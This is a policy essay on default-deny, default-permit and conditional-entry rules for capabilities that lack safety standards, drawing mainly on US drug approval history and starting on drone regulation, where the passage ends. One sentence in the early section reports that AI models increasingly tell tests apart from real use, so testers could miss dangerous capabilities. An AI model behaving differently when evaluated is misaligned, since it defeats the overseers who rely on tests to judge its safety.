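# Default-deny and default-permit rules for new AI capabilities before safety standards exist

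## What can happen to a new capability before a safety standard exists

A new capability often arrives before anyone has agreed how to check whether it is safe. A company may have a drone that can carry a parcel across a city, or an AI model that can find security flaws in other people's software, but neither the company nor the government knows of a test that would settle whether the public should have it. The outcome then usually depends on a default, a rule that applies unless somebody steps in to change it. Such rules were often written years earlier for another purpose.

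A safety standard is an agreed, checkable test or requirement for deciding whether a product is safe enough. The standards gap is the period when a capability is ready for use but has no safety standard.

### What a standard does, and why it tends to come late

A safety standard defines what a developer must prove and when a regulator should approve. Carmakers have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Operators of British offshore oil and gas installations must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, contrasts both industries with frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time), which lack comparable standards.

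In mid-2026, without a safety standard to apply, the US government used export controls against one developer's models and reportedly asked another developer to delay a release. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes drug-style licensing but considered it better than this procedure, because a drug regulator must at least base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

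*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, argues that a credible standard has to actually reduce harm, and that evidence of compliance should be good enough to reveal shoddy work and attempts to game the rules.

Standards come late largely because people need to know how a product fails to write a good test, and much of that knowledge comes from use, which may not be allowed until the product passes the test. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025), a study of how law treats innovation, notes that there are no real-life data on a product's effects before it goes on sale, that the inventor holds most of the existing knowledge, and that the regulator starts learning only after the firm has already spent time and money. Controlled trials can supply evidence before approval, but in most sectors that require prior approval, producing it takes years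 and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, the people in a trial may not resemble the people who will use the product, which is one reason drug regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

The speed of AI development makes the circle harder to break. Existing international standards for AI risk mostly address narrow systems, built for limited tasks, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to replace them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that drafters must either revise requirements as fast as the technology changes or rely on phrases such as "best practices", which give an auditor little to check.

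Laws can also fall behind the technology, and they take longer to change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rules that apply to a model once its training has used a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to raise capability by using more computing power when the model answers, which a training threshold does not count. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Waiting longer for laboratory results may therefore not produce the missing standard. They call this an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

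### Three treatments, and the parts of a default

During the gap, the law or the developer can treat a capability in one of three ways:

- Default-deny: nobody may use the capability until an authority, or the developer's own rule, permits it. An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.
- Default-permit: anyone may use the capability unless and until someone with the power to stop it does so. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to launch a new computer or program, as Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, observes.
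- Conditional entry: people may use the capability in limited numbers, places or time, usually with reporting duties. The European Union can authorise a medicine for a year at a time on thinner data than usual while the company completes its studies.

Thierer, an American policy analyst, defines a policy default as the regulatory standard that innovators face before releasing a product. Legally, a default has three parts that can vary independently.

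A default rule has two parts. The first is what people may do if nobody acts. Inaction is common because agencies run short of staff and legislatures deadlock. The second is the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses when it is inconclusive. Before a safety standard exists, the evidence is nearly always inconclusive, so the burden of proof alone can decide the outcome. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that future AI models with security risks should reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. Under his proposal, a model stays unreleased if nobody acts, and the developer must prove it safe. The proposal leaves open what would count as proof, a weakness that *An FDA for AI Would Make America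 Less Safe* criticizes. The presidential order that followed in June did not create such a regime, but it began to close the standards gap. According to an analysis at Just Security, it started work on a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities, which any compulsory review would need.

The remaining part is who can change the outcome, and how fast. Officials may be able to grant an exemption or waiver, which is case-by-case permission to do what a rule would otherwise forbid. They may also use enforcement discretion, which is a regulator's announced choice not to enforce a rule that legally applies, or a regulatory sandbox, which is a time-limited programme in which chosen firms operate under supervision and relaxed rules. After a product has entered use, officials may be able to withdraw it by recall, suspension or order. A ban with quick exemptions may therefore allow more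 products than an open market in which an official can pull any product overnight.

A strict rule can also be weakened in practice. American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration to certify an airliner before it carries passengers, but after two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation concluded that the agency had delegated too much of that authority to Boeing's engineers. When a default-deny rule is a developer's voluntary promise, the developer can lift it and has a commercial reason to do so. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

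### False approval and false refusal

Any of these arrangements will produce mistakes: false approvals, which let in products that turn out to do more harm than good, and false refusals, which keep out or delay products that would have done more good than harm. Larouche and Yu call a false approval a Type II error and a false refusal a Type I error, but the plain names are less ambiguous because the numbering depends on which hypothesis one starts from. Both mistakes can still happen once a standard exists. Drug regulators have some of the most developed testing rules in any industry, yet the FDA authorised the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 while its European and Japanese counterparts turned it down, so at least one side was wrong.

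The victims of a false approval tend to be identifiable. They have doctors and sometimes lawyers, and in medicine the law requires companies and regulators to collect reports about them. One long-standing estimate, extrapolated from American data, puts deaths from adverse drug reactions in the European Union at about 197,000 a year. Most of those deaths may not involve a false approval, since a drug can kill some patients and still do far more good than harm, but the estimate shows how extensive the systems for detecting this kind of harm are.

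A patient who dies while a cure awaits approval looks like any other patient who died of the disease, so nobody files a report. Some false refusals are even harder to detect because the firm dropped the project over the cost of approval or an ambiguous rule, and no authority ever refused anything. The astronomer Martin Rees calls this "the hidden cost of saying no", a phrase that *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) also uses. An official who worries about blame therefore has more reason to fear approving something harmful than refusing something beneficial, whichever mistake does more harm.

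The asymmetry has exceptions. A false refusal becomes visible when another country admits the same product earlier and benefits from it. A false approval can go unnoticed when it does a small amount of harm to each of many people. Larouche and Yu argue that this happened with social networks, where problems of privacy, children's mental health and disinformation had become serious before policymakers revised their relaxed view of the digital sector.

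### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Two general philosophies underlie most arguments over defaults. Thierer (2016) sets out the first in *Permissionless Innovation*, arguing that experiments with new technologies and business models should generally be allowed, and that anyone who wants to stop one in advance must justify doing so. Much of the book concerns growth and freedom, but its most relevant argument for the standards gap is about learning. People find out how a product fails by using it, and they develop remedies from those failures. A rule that forbids use until the failures are known therefore prevents people from getting the knowledge needed to lift it. Meanwhile, hazards that the new product would have reduced continue to do harm. Rules written in advance will also miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so precaution can be too narrow as well as too broad.

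Thierer accepts some limits. He notes that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and says precaution might make sense where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The 2016 book combines such conditions, but the 2022 essay joins them with "or", which would justify much more precaution because any one of them could be enough. The essay also places autonomous weapons among the technologies that should be forbidden.

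The usual reply is that trial and error works only when society can survive the error and somebody notices it. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that advanced AI may not meet these conditions, because dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after release and the consequences could be irreversible. The paper shares Thierer's premise that tests before release cannot reveal everything, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should step in even earlier. The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone could undo the damage. Requiring "highly probable" harm before allowing precaution is also difficult because, before standards exist, people usually lack the data to estimate the probability. Even if they had the data, a small chance of a very large disaster would not meet that threshold.

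The precautionary principle has a weaker and a stronger version. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, drawn up at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998, calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. Only this stronger version comes close to default-deny, and even its measures could stop short of a ban, since it calls for examining every alternative, "including no action". Thierer describes the principle as barring innovations until their developers prove that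 they will cause no harm, which is stricter than either text.

One argument for precaution is fairness. Background material from CalEPA (2016), California's environmental agency, criticizes the typical arrangement, in which the public has to prove a substance dangerous while its makers are presumed innocent. Since the maker profits from the product and holds most of the information about it, it seems reasonable to ask the maker to prove it safe. Another argument is that some harms, such as a death or an extinction, are irreversible, while a company can still launch a delayed product the next year.

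Critics answer that refusal also carries risks. The law professor Cass Sunstein, whom Thierer quotes, objects to averting one catastrophe by steps that create another, and Frank Cross of the University of Texas remarks that there is "no such thing as a risk-free lunch". Delaying a medicine can cause deaths as surely as releasing a dangerous one. This objection is strong against the Wingspread version, which doesn't require weighing a precaution's benefits against its drawbacks, but much weaker against the Rio version, where the word "cost-effective" already requires such a comparison.

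### Protective and permissive law

Larouche and Yu move from philosophies to actual legal systems and find two families of rules, which correspond closely to default-deny and default-permit.

| | Protective law | Permissive law |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The risk is significant | The risk is acceptable |
| Entry to the market | Only after testing and authorisation | Free, subject to general law |
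| Evidence about risk | The invention and abstract cases of use | The invention and data from actual use |
| Error it tries hardest to avoid | False approval | False refusal |
| Characteristic weakness | The authority knows too little when it decides | Risks grow unnoticed ("risk creep") |

Law in most countries is generally permissive. A legislature that wants a protective exception must define what it covers, such as drugs, aircraft or medical devices. The default for a new capability can therefore depend on whether it fits an old definition, before anyone has looked at its risks. Drones caused trouble for this reason, because existing aviation law was designed for crewed commercial aircraft and hobby models.

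Under permissive law, firms are still answerable for harm through liability and consumer law, and the threat of large damages is meant to partly replace prior approval. That threat has been weak in the digital sector because product liability has generally covered physical goods and legislators gave online intermediaries broad immunity. Permissive law also relies on competition, because when customers have no alternative, their use of a product is little evidence that they accept its risks.

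Larouche and Yu hold that an invention must fall under either the permissive or the protective approach, not a mix of the two. Conditional entry does not fit neatly into this division, and their own footnotes list Europe's conditional authorisation of medicines among the ways regulators have softened prior approval. They think neither approach is adequate for AI, the permissive one because of risk creep and the protective one because authorities lack the expertise to judge systems that change so quickly. They would have regulators and other affected people discuss an invention with its developers while it is still taking shape. That would require firms to speak frankly and authorities to understand them, and neither is certain.

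### Four questions for comparing cases

Four questions can be used to compare the default rules for drugs, drones and language models. What was the default, officially and in practice? Who could change it, how, and how quickly? What injuries did permitted products cause, what benefits were lost through refusal or delay, and how much did compliance cost? And what did anyone learn about safety?

The last question concerns safety learning, meaning evidence about harm and how to prevent it, gained from tests, limited use or general use. Neither default guarantees such evidence. A ban without trials produces no evidence about the product, and open sale produces little if nobody has to report problems. Bengio and colleagues find that missing incident reports make it hard to tell how well current AI safety practices work. The value of the evidence also depends on whether someone can still withdraw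 the product once the evidence shows harm, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally.

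## Drug approval in the United States: from approval by silence to approval by decision

American drug law has used both defaults. Until 1938, a company could sell a new medicine without seeking approval. From 1938 to 1962, a company had to submit an application, which took effect automatically if the FDA did not act in time. Since 1962, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval. Economists have argued about the effects of these rules since the early 1970s.

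### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the sixty-day clock

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections then taken as tablets or powder. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance before sending out 633 shipments. Nobody checked whether it was poisonous, because the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

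The problem was that nobody was required to check whether the drug was safe. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could destroy the kidneys.

To withdraw the drug, the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and it recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the product as misbranded because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Had Massengill called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no power to recover it. The company paid a fine of $26,100, which Bren (2001), writing in the FDA's magazine, gives as the legal maximum.

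Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938), which required a company to file an application with full reports of its safety investigations before selling a new drug. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government refused it or postponed the date, to no later than 180 days after filing. Officials had to refuse the application if tests showed the drug was unsafe, if the tests were inadequate, or if there was too little information to decide whether the drug was safe.

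The 1938 Act therefore separated what happened if nobody acted from who carried the burden of proof. The company could sell the drug unless an official acted in time, but if one did, the company carried the burden of proof. Once the drug was on sale, the burden moved to the government, which had to hold a hearing and find either that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or that the application contained an untrue statement. A problem that a reviewer missed in the first two months could be hard to correct later.

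### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative on sale in Germany since 1957. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review.

In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey described how the sixty-day deadline worked in practice. The agency had about a dozen medical reviewers, several of them part-time. Someone reminded them on the fifty-ninth day of each application, because a drug would be approved automatically if they forgot its file, and Kelsey understood that this had happened once. A reviewer who was not satisfied could write to the company that its application was incomplete, if the letter gave specific reasons. The company then had to resubmit, and the sixty days began again.

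Kelsey sent the first such letter on 10 November 1960, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* She and her two fellow reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, had all found gaps. Many of the doctors' reports in the file read like testimonials. Richardson-Merrell kept sending material and complaining to her superiors, partly because it wanted the drug on sale for the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best.

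Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after months on thalidomide. She reasoned that a substance that could do this to an adult might also harm a fetus exposed for as long, and she asked the company for evidence about the drug's effects in pregnancy. The company had studied only late pregnancy. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to a wave of severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Bren reports an estimate of more than 10,000 affected children in 46 countries.

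Kelsey never had proof that thalidomide caused birth defects. She later said she objected largely because "there was no evidence that it was safe", and under the 1938 Act's burden of proof, that was enough. But the review deadline meant she had to refuse repeatedly, and a tired or more obliging reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. Weak powers to withdraw approvals also gave reviewers a reason to be stricter before granting them. Kelsey recalled that withdrawal was tedious, so it was better to settle every doubt beforehand.

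The decisive evidence against thalidomide came from countries that had allowed its sale. American caution protected American families but produced very little of that evidence, though it could have contributed more. A German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen the same deformities, and only Cincinnati, Richardson-Merrell's home city, reported cases. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so the absence of cases elsewhere seemed to be evidence that the drug was not the cause, when it should have been evidence that it was.

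Cincinnati had cases despite the American ban because the 1938 Act exempted drugs sent to qualified experts for investigation. Under this exemption, Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients. The company told some of the doctors that they need not bother much with records. Bren counts 17 American children born with thalidomide-related deformities. This was conditional entry, but the conditions did not work, and the distribution caused injuries while yielding almost no usable data.

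### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on drug controls had been stuck in Congress for years. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page, and in October President Kennedy signed a rewritten version of the bill. The new law, the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, changed nearly every part of the default.

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| If the agency does nothing | The drug may go on sale | The drug stays off the market |
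| Time limit | 60 days, extendable to 180 | 180 days to approve or offer a hearing |
| What the company must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Testing on patients | Exempt if done by qualified experts | Officials may first require animal tests, records and reports; doctors must normally obtain consent |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Evidence that the drug is unsafe, or a false application | Also, evidence that no longer shows it to be safe or effective |
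| Emergencies | Hearing first | Immediate suspension for an imminent hazard |

The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) summarised the central change: drug applications no longer took effect automatically but needed "affirmative approval". People who call for drug-style licensing of AI models usually have this arrangement in mind. The company now also bore the burden of proof after approval, since the government no longer had to show that a drug was dangerous before removing it.

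Critics would later blame the effectiveness requirement for most of the law's cost. The safety clause of 1938 had stopped thalidomide, and a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have, because the drug worked well as a sleeping pill. The effectiveness requirement addressed the separate problem of useless medicines, which patients paid for and sometimes took in place of something better.

### Turning a phrase into a standard

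Congress required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and defined it as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, but this definition was still too general to serve as a checkable test. In 1970 the FDA issued rules on what such an investigation had to contain. The current version covers the choice of a comparison group, the assignment of patients to treatments, precautions against bias, reliable measurement and proper analysis. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that the purpose is to separate the effect of the drug from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Because Congress had written "investigations" in the plural, the agency normally expected two trials.

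Congress treated the old applications for drugs already on sale as approved, but required the FDA to check whether those drugs were effective. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences for help in April 1966, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013), and expert panels spent three years grading the drugs. The agency then had to turn the grades into legal decisions. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* counts more than 3,400 drugs, and an even larger number of similar products that had entered the market without any approval.

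By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still pending. Nearly a third of the drugs that had passed a safety-only review did not meet the new standard. This is probably the best argument for the 1962 law, but "ineffective" here meant lacking substantial evidence, and a company might not have thought an old and unprofitable drug worth a trial.

The review also shows how much the default matters when the standard stays the same. A new drug could not be sold until its maker produced the evidence, while an old drug could stay on sale until the FDA finished its proceedings. The maker of an old drug therefore had a strong incentive to prolong them. On 27 May 2026, the agency published a final decision on one group of hormone combinations in a case that dates from the 1970s. A few cases remain open, and those drugs can still be sold.

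### What the law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first major estimate of the costs in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the drug market before 1962 to project how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards without the amendments, then compared the projection with the actual number. He reported annual averages and counted new chemical entities, which contain a single compound never sold before, separately from other new products such as combinations of existing compounds.

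| Period | New chemical entities | Other new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

Peltzman then used the demand for earlier drugs to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients, and subtracted the savings from avoiding useless drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, reports the result as a net loss of $300–400 million a year. It also reports that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of drugs that were ineffective.

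That last finding is hard to reconcile with the review of old drugs. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would abandon a useless drug once they had tried it, so if the old market had been full of such drugs, sales of new products would have fallen after the first few years more often than they did. The FDA's experts looked at trial data and found that about a third of the old drugs lacked adequate support. Sales and trial data cannot both be good measures of effectiveness. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients, many of whom would have recovered anyway, is unlikely to notice that a drug does nothing, which is why controlled trials were required. If sales are a weak guide to whether drugs work, they are also a weak guide to what the missing drugs were worth, and Peltzman's dollar figure depends on sales.

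Peltzman's count of new drugs is harder to dismiss, but critics have two good objections. First, the decline began before the law. His table shows that new drugs other than new chemical entities fell by about a third between 1955–58 and 1959–62. New chemical entities look steady until 1962 only because he averaged them over four-year periods. Their annual number peaked around 1959 and was already falling when Congress acted. Second, new drugs also became scarcer abroad, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s.

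Economists later tried to separate these causes by using the British industry as a control. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This comparison suggests that a cause common to both countries explains much of the decline, and that American regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. It would understate the effect of regulation, though, because Britain set up its own safety review after thalidomide and British companies also wanted to sell to Americans. Peltzman probably blamed the amendments for too much of the decline, but their effect is still large after accounting for the objections.

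A second line of research compared when drugs reached patients. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States, and the phrase "drug lag" caught on. Beta-blockers, a class of heart medicines, became the standard example. British doctors could prescribe propranolol from 1965, while the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 or for high blood pressure until 1976. But Britain also allowed the sale of practolol, another beta-blocker, which damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. Practolol was never allowed on the US market, and counting missing drugs makes its absence look like as great a loss as the absence of propranolol.

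### Paying for faster decisions

The 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days to review an application but set no penalty for taking longer. By the late 1980s the average review lasted more than two years. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire reviewers with the money, in return for agreeing to deadlines. Congress did not restore approval by silence, so a drug stayed unapproved if the FDA missed its deadline. By the end of the 1990s the typical review took about a year.

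Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of no more than about 56,000 years of life, even on extreme assumptions. If those figures are roughly right, slow approval had been causing more loss of life than faster approval did.

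*The Risk We Bear* (Olson 2008) found that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious adverse reactions after approval, including hospitalisations and deaths. The study includes drugs that stayed on the market, which Philipson and colleagues' upper bound leaves out. However, the FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for the sickest patients, so the association may partly reflect how sick the patients were, even after statistical adjustment. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety changed little at first sight. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the share was about 3.1 percent for drugs approved in 1985–92 and about 3.5 percent for those approved in 1993–2000.

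The deadlines may have caused some of the trouble. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline, and that drugs approved then were more likely to be withdrawn later or to need severe new warnings than drugs approved at other times. So a deadline can push reviewers towards approval even when missing it has no legal effect on the drug.

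Philipson and Olson can both be right, because faster review can injure more people and still save more than it injures. Whether it does depends on the disease, which an average over all drugs does not show.

### How strict should a trial be?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out the answer disease by disease. A trial can go wrong in two ways: a useless drug can pass by luck, with probability α, and a working drug can fail by bad luck, with probability β. The usual standard sets α at 2.5 percent for every disease. Isakov and colleagues instead chose the threshold and the size of the trial that minimise the total expected harm. Simplified, their quantity is

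expected harm = P(useless) × α × N × c₁ + P(works) × β × N × c₂ + harm during the trial

where N is the number of patients who might take the drug, c₁ is the harm its side effects do to each patient if it is useless, and c₂ is the harm the disease does to each patient who goes without a drug that works. Tightening the threshold lowers α but raises β. A larger trial can lower both, but more participants then take a useless drug or miss a useful one.

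The best α depends mainly on the ratio of c₂ to c₁. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, so refusing a working drug is far worse than approving a useless one, and the best α is about 24 to 28 percent, roughly ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it is 1.2 to 1.5 percent, stricter than the usual limit. By this calculation, the FDA was too cautious with pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient with prostate cancer drugs because it applied the same limit to very different diseases.

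The calculation assumes even odds that a drug works, which is generous for cancer. Suppose instead that only one candidate in ten works and a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. With α at 25 percent, about seven in ten of the drugs that pass would be useless. A dying patient might reasonably accept those odds for one drug, but a doctor with ten approved drugs would not know which three work, and once the drugs are on sale, patients have less reason to join the trials that would show which ones do. A loose threshold makes much more sense if approval is provisional and testing continues, an arrangement that AIDS activists helped bring about.

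### AIDS and accelerated approval

In the mid-1980s people with AIDS usually died within a couple of years, and no approved drug treated HIV. The FDA approved the first, AZT, in March 1987, after investigators stopped a trial early because 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. Activists, many of whom thought a ban on untested drugs protected nobody, wanted later drugs approved as quickly, and in October 1988 they surrounded the agency's headquarters.

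A 1987 FDA rule let seriously ill patients take some drugs that were still in trials. A 1988 rule, which the agency's 2026 draft still cites, told reviewers to use broad scientific judgement for life-threatening diseases, especially where no satisfactory alternative existed. A later "parallel track" supplied HIV drugs to people who could not join a trial, while the trial continued.

Accelerated approval, which the FDA established in December 1992, went furthest. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as a blood test or the size of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict benefit but does not itself show that patients feel better or live longer. The company must still complete further trials, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug if those trials fail.

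Approving drugs based on surrogate measures worked very well for HIV, because the amount of virus in the blood turned out to predict survival. The FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made combination therapy possible, in 42 days in 1996, and American deaths from the disease fell by nearly half the following year. Other surrogates have been misleading. In 1989 a large trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also raised the death rate. Doctors had been prescribing them widely because patients' electrocardiograms looked better.

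Accelerated approval therefore depends on follow-up trials to confirm that drugs help patients, and the record of those trials is mixed. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval in 2013–17, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval; 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were unresolved. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that about a third of 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

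Companies have little reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly, because a drug earns the same money before the trial is finished and may earn nothing if it fails. Removing a drug that fails can also take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a treatment to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial had failed by 2019, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023. At the end of 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Congress also streamlined the withdrawal process. The first change is probably more useful, because a trial that has already enrolled its patients does not depend on the company's willingness to pursue it after launch.

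Regular approval can also rest on weak evidence. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports on a 2026 *JAMA* study that found that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogate endpoints. These approvals relied on the same kind of evidence as accelerated approvals but did not carry the same conditions. A 2023 RAPS report describes 21 drugs that the FDA approved even though at least one main result in their principal trials showed no effect. Some of those decisions may have been sound, since a drug can fail on one main measure and clearly succeed on another. *FDA Approved — And Ineffective*, an investigation of 429 drugs approved from 2013 to 2022, concludes that most lacked adequate evidence that they worked, and that dozens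 stayed on sale after later studies failed to show a benefit.

### One trial instead of two

Since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one good trial with confirmatory evidence, but two trials remained the official expectation. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default, as reported in Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. In June the agency issued draft guidance to match. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), the draft moves the focus from two trials to the one-trial option, which had been the exception.

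The FDA's practice had changed long before the announcement. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of supporting studies was one.

Requiring a second successful trial makes it much less likely that a useless drug will be approved by luck. At the usual threshold, a useless drug passes one trial 1 time in 40 and two independent trials 1 time in 1,600. Suppose again that one candidate in ten works and a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. A drug that passes one trial still has a 20 percent chance of being useless, but after a second success the chance falls below 1 percent. However, only 81 percent of working drugs would pass both trials, and everyone waits longer. If half of all candidates work, a drug that passes one trial has less than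 a 3 percent chance of being useless, so the case for a second trial is much weaker.

The draft partly follows this reasoning. It says that the usual 2.5 percent threshold may be too loose for a single trial when scientists understand little about the disease and the drug. It allows either a sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from trials of related drugs or diseases, or a "highly persuasive" trial with support from early studies. Where the need is great, the FDA may accept more uncertainty, and the draft explicitly weighs that against the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective treatment. This is closer to Isakov and colleagues' approach than a fixed two-trial rule was. But it is harder for outsiders to check than a count of trials, because whether a trial is "highly persuasive" is a judgement.

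European regulators are less keen on approving drugs on the basis of a single trial. They have accepted single trials since 2001, but only exceptionally compelling ones. In September 2026 the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", Clinical Supply Leader reports. A company that wants to sell in both the United States and Europe may still end up running two trials.

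In October 2026 the FDA published a new framework for rare-disease drugs. An analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game". Makary and Prasad have both left their posts. According to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026), Brenner became acting commissioner for a second time in December, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. Only Congress can remove the requirement for a positive decision. But the amount of evidence needed for approval depends largely on non-binding guidance, so the next commissioner could go back to asking for two trials without a vote in Congress.

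## Commercial drones in the United States: a ban relaxed by exemption

American aviation law was not written with small drones in mind, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied the existing rules to them. Those rules required certificates that small drones could not get, so businesses could not legally fly them for pay, although Congress had never voted for a ban. The FAA began to relax the ban in 2014, first by exempting individual companies and later through general rules. As of early December 2026, it had still not issued the rule that would make long-distance flights routine.

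### How a missing certificate became a ban

American law requires a civil aircraft to have a registration, an airworthiness certificate and a certified pilot. The FAA's policy notice *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) stated that nobody could fly a drone without "specific authority". The authority required depended on who was flying and why. Government bodies could apply for a certificate of waiver or authorization, and the FAA had issued more than 50 of these in two years. The FAA asked hobbyists only to follow voluntary guidelines from 1981, such as staying below 400 feet. Companies needed an airworthiness certificate.

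The FAA was issuing airworthiness certificates for drones only in its experimental category. It had issued five, for purposes such as research and crew training, and its rules barred paid work with experimental aircraft. The agency acknowledged in the notice that standards for drones still had to be developed. A company that wanted to sell aerial photographs of crops therefore could not apply for any certificate that would allow the work, whereas a drug company in 2007 knew what kind of evidence to send to the FDA.

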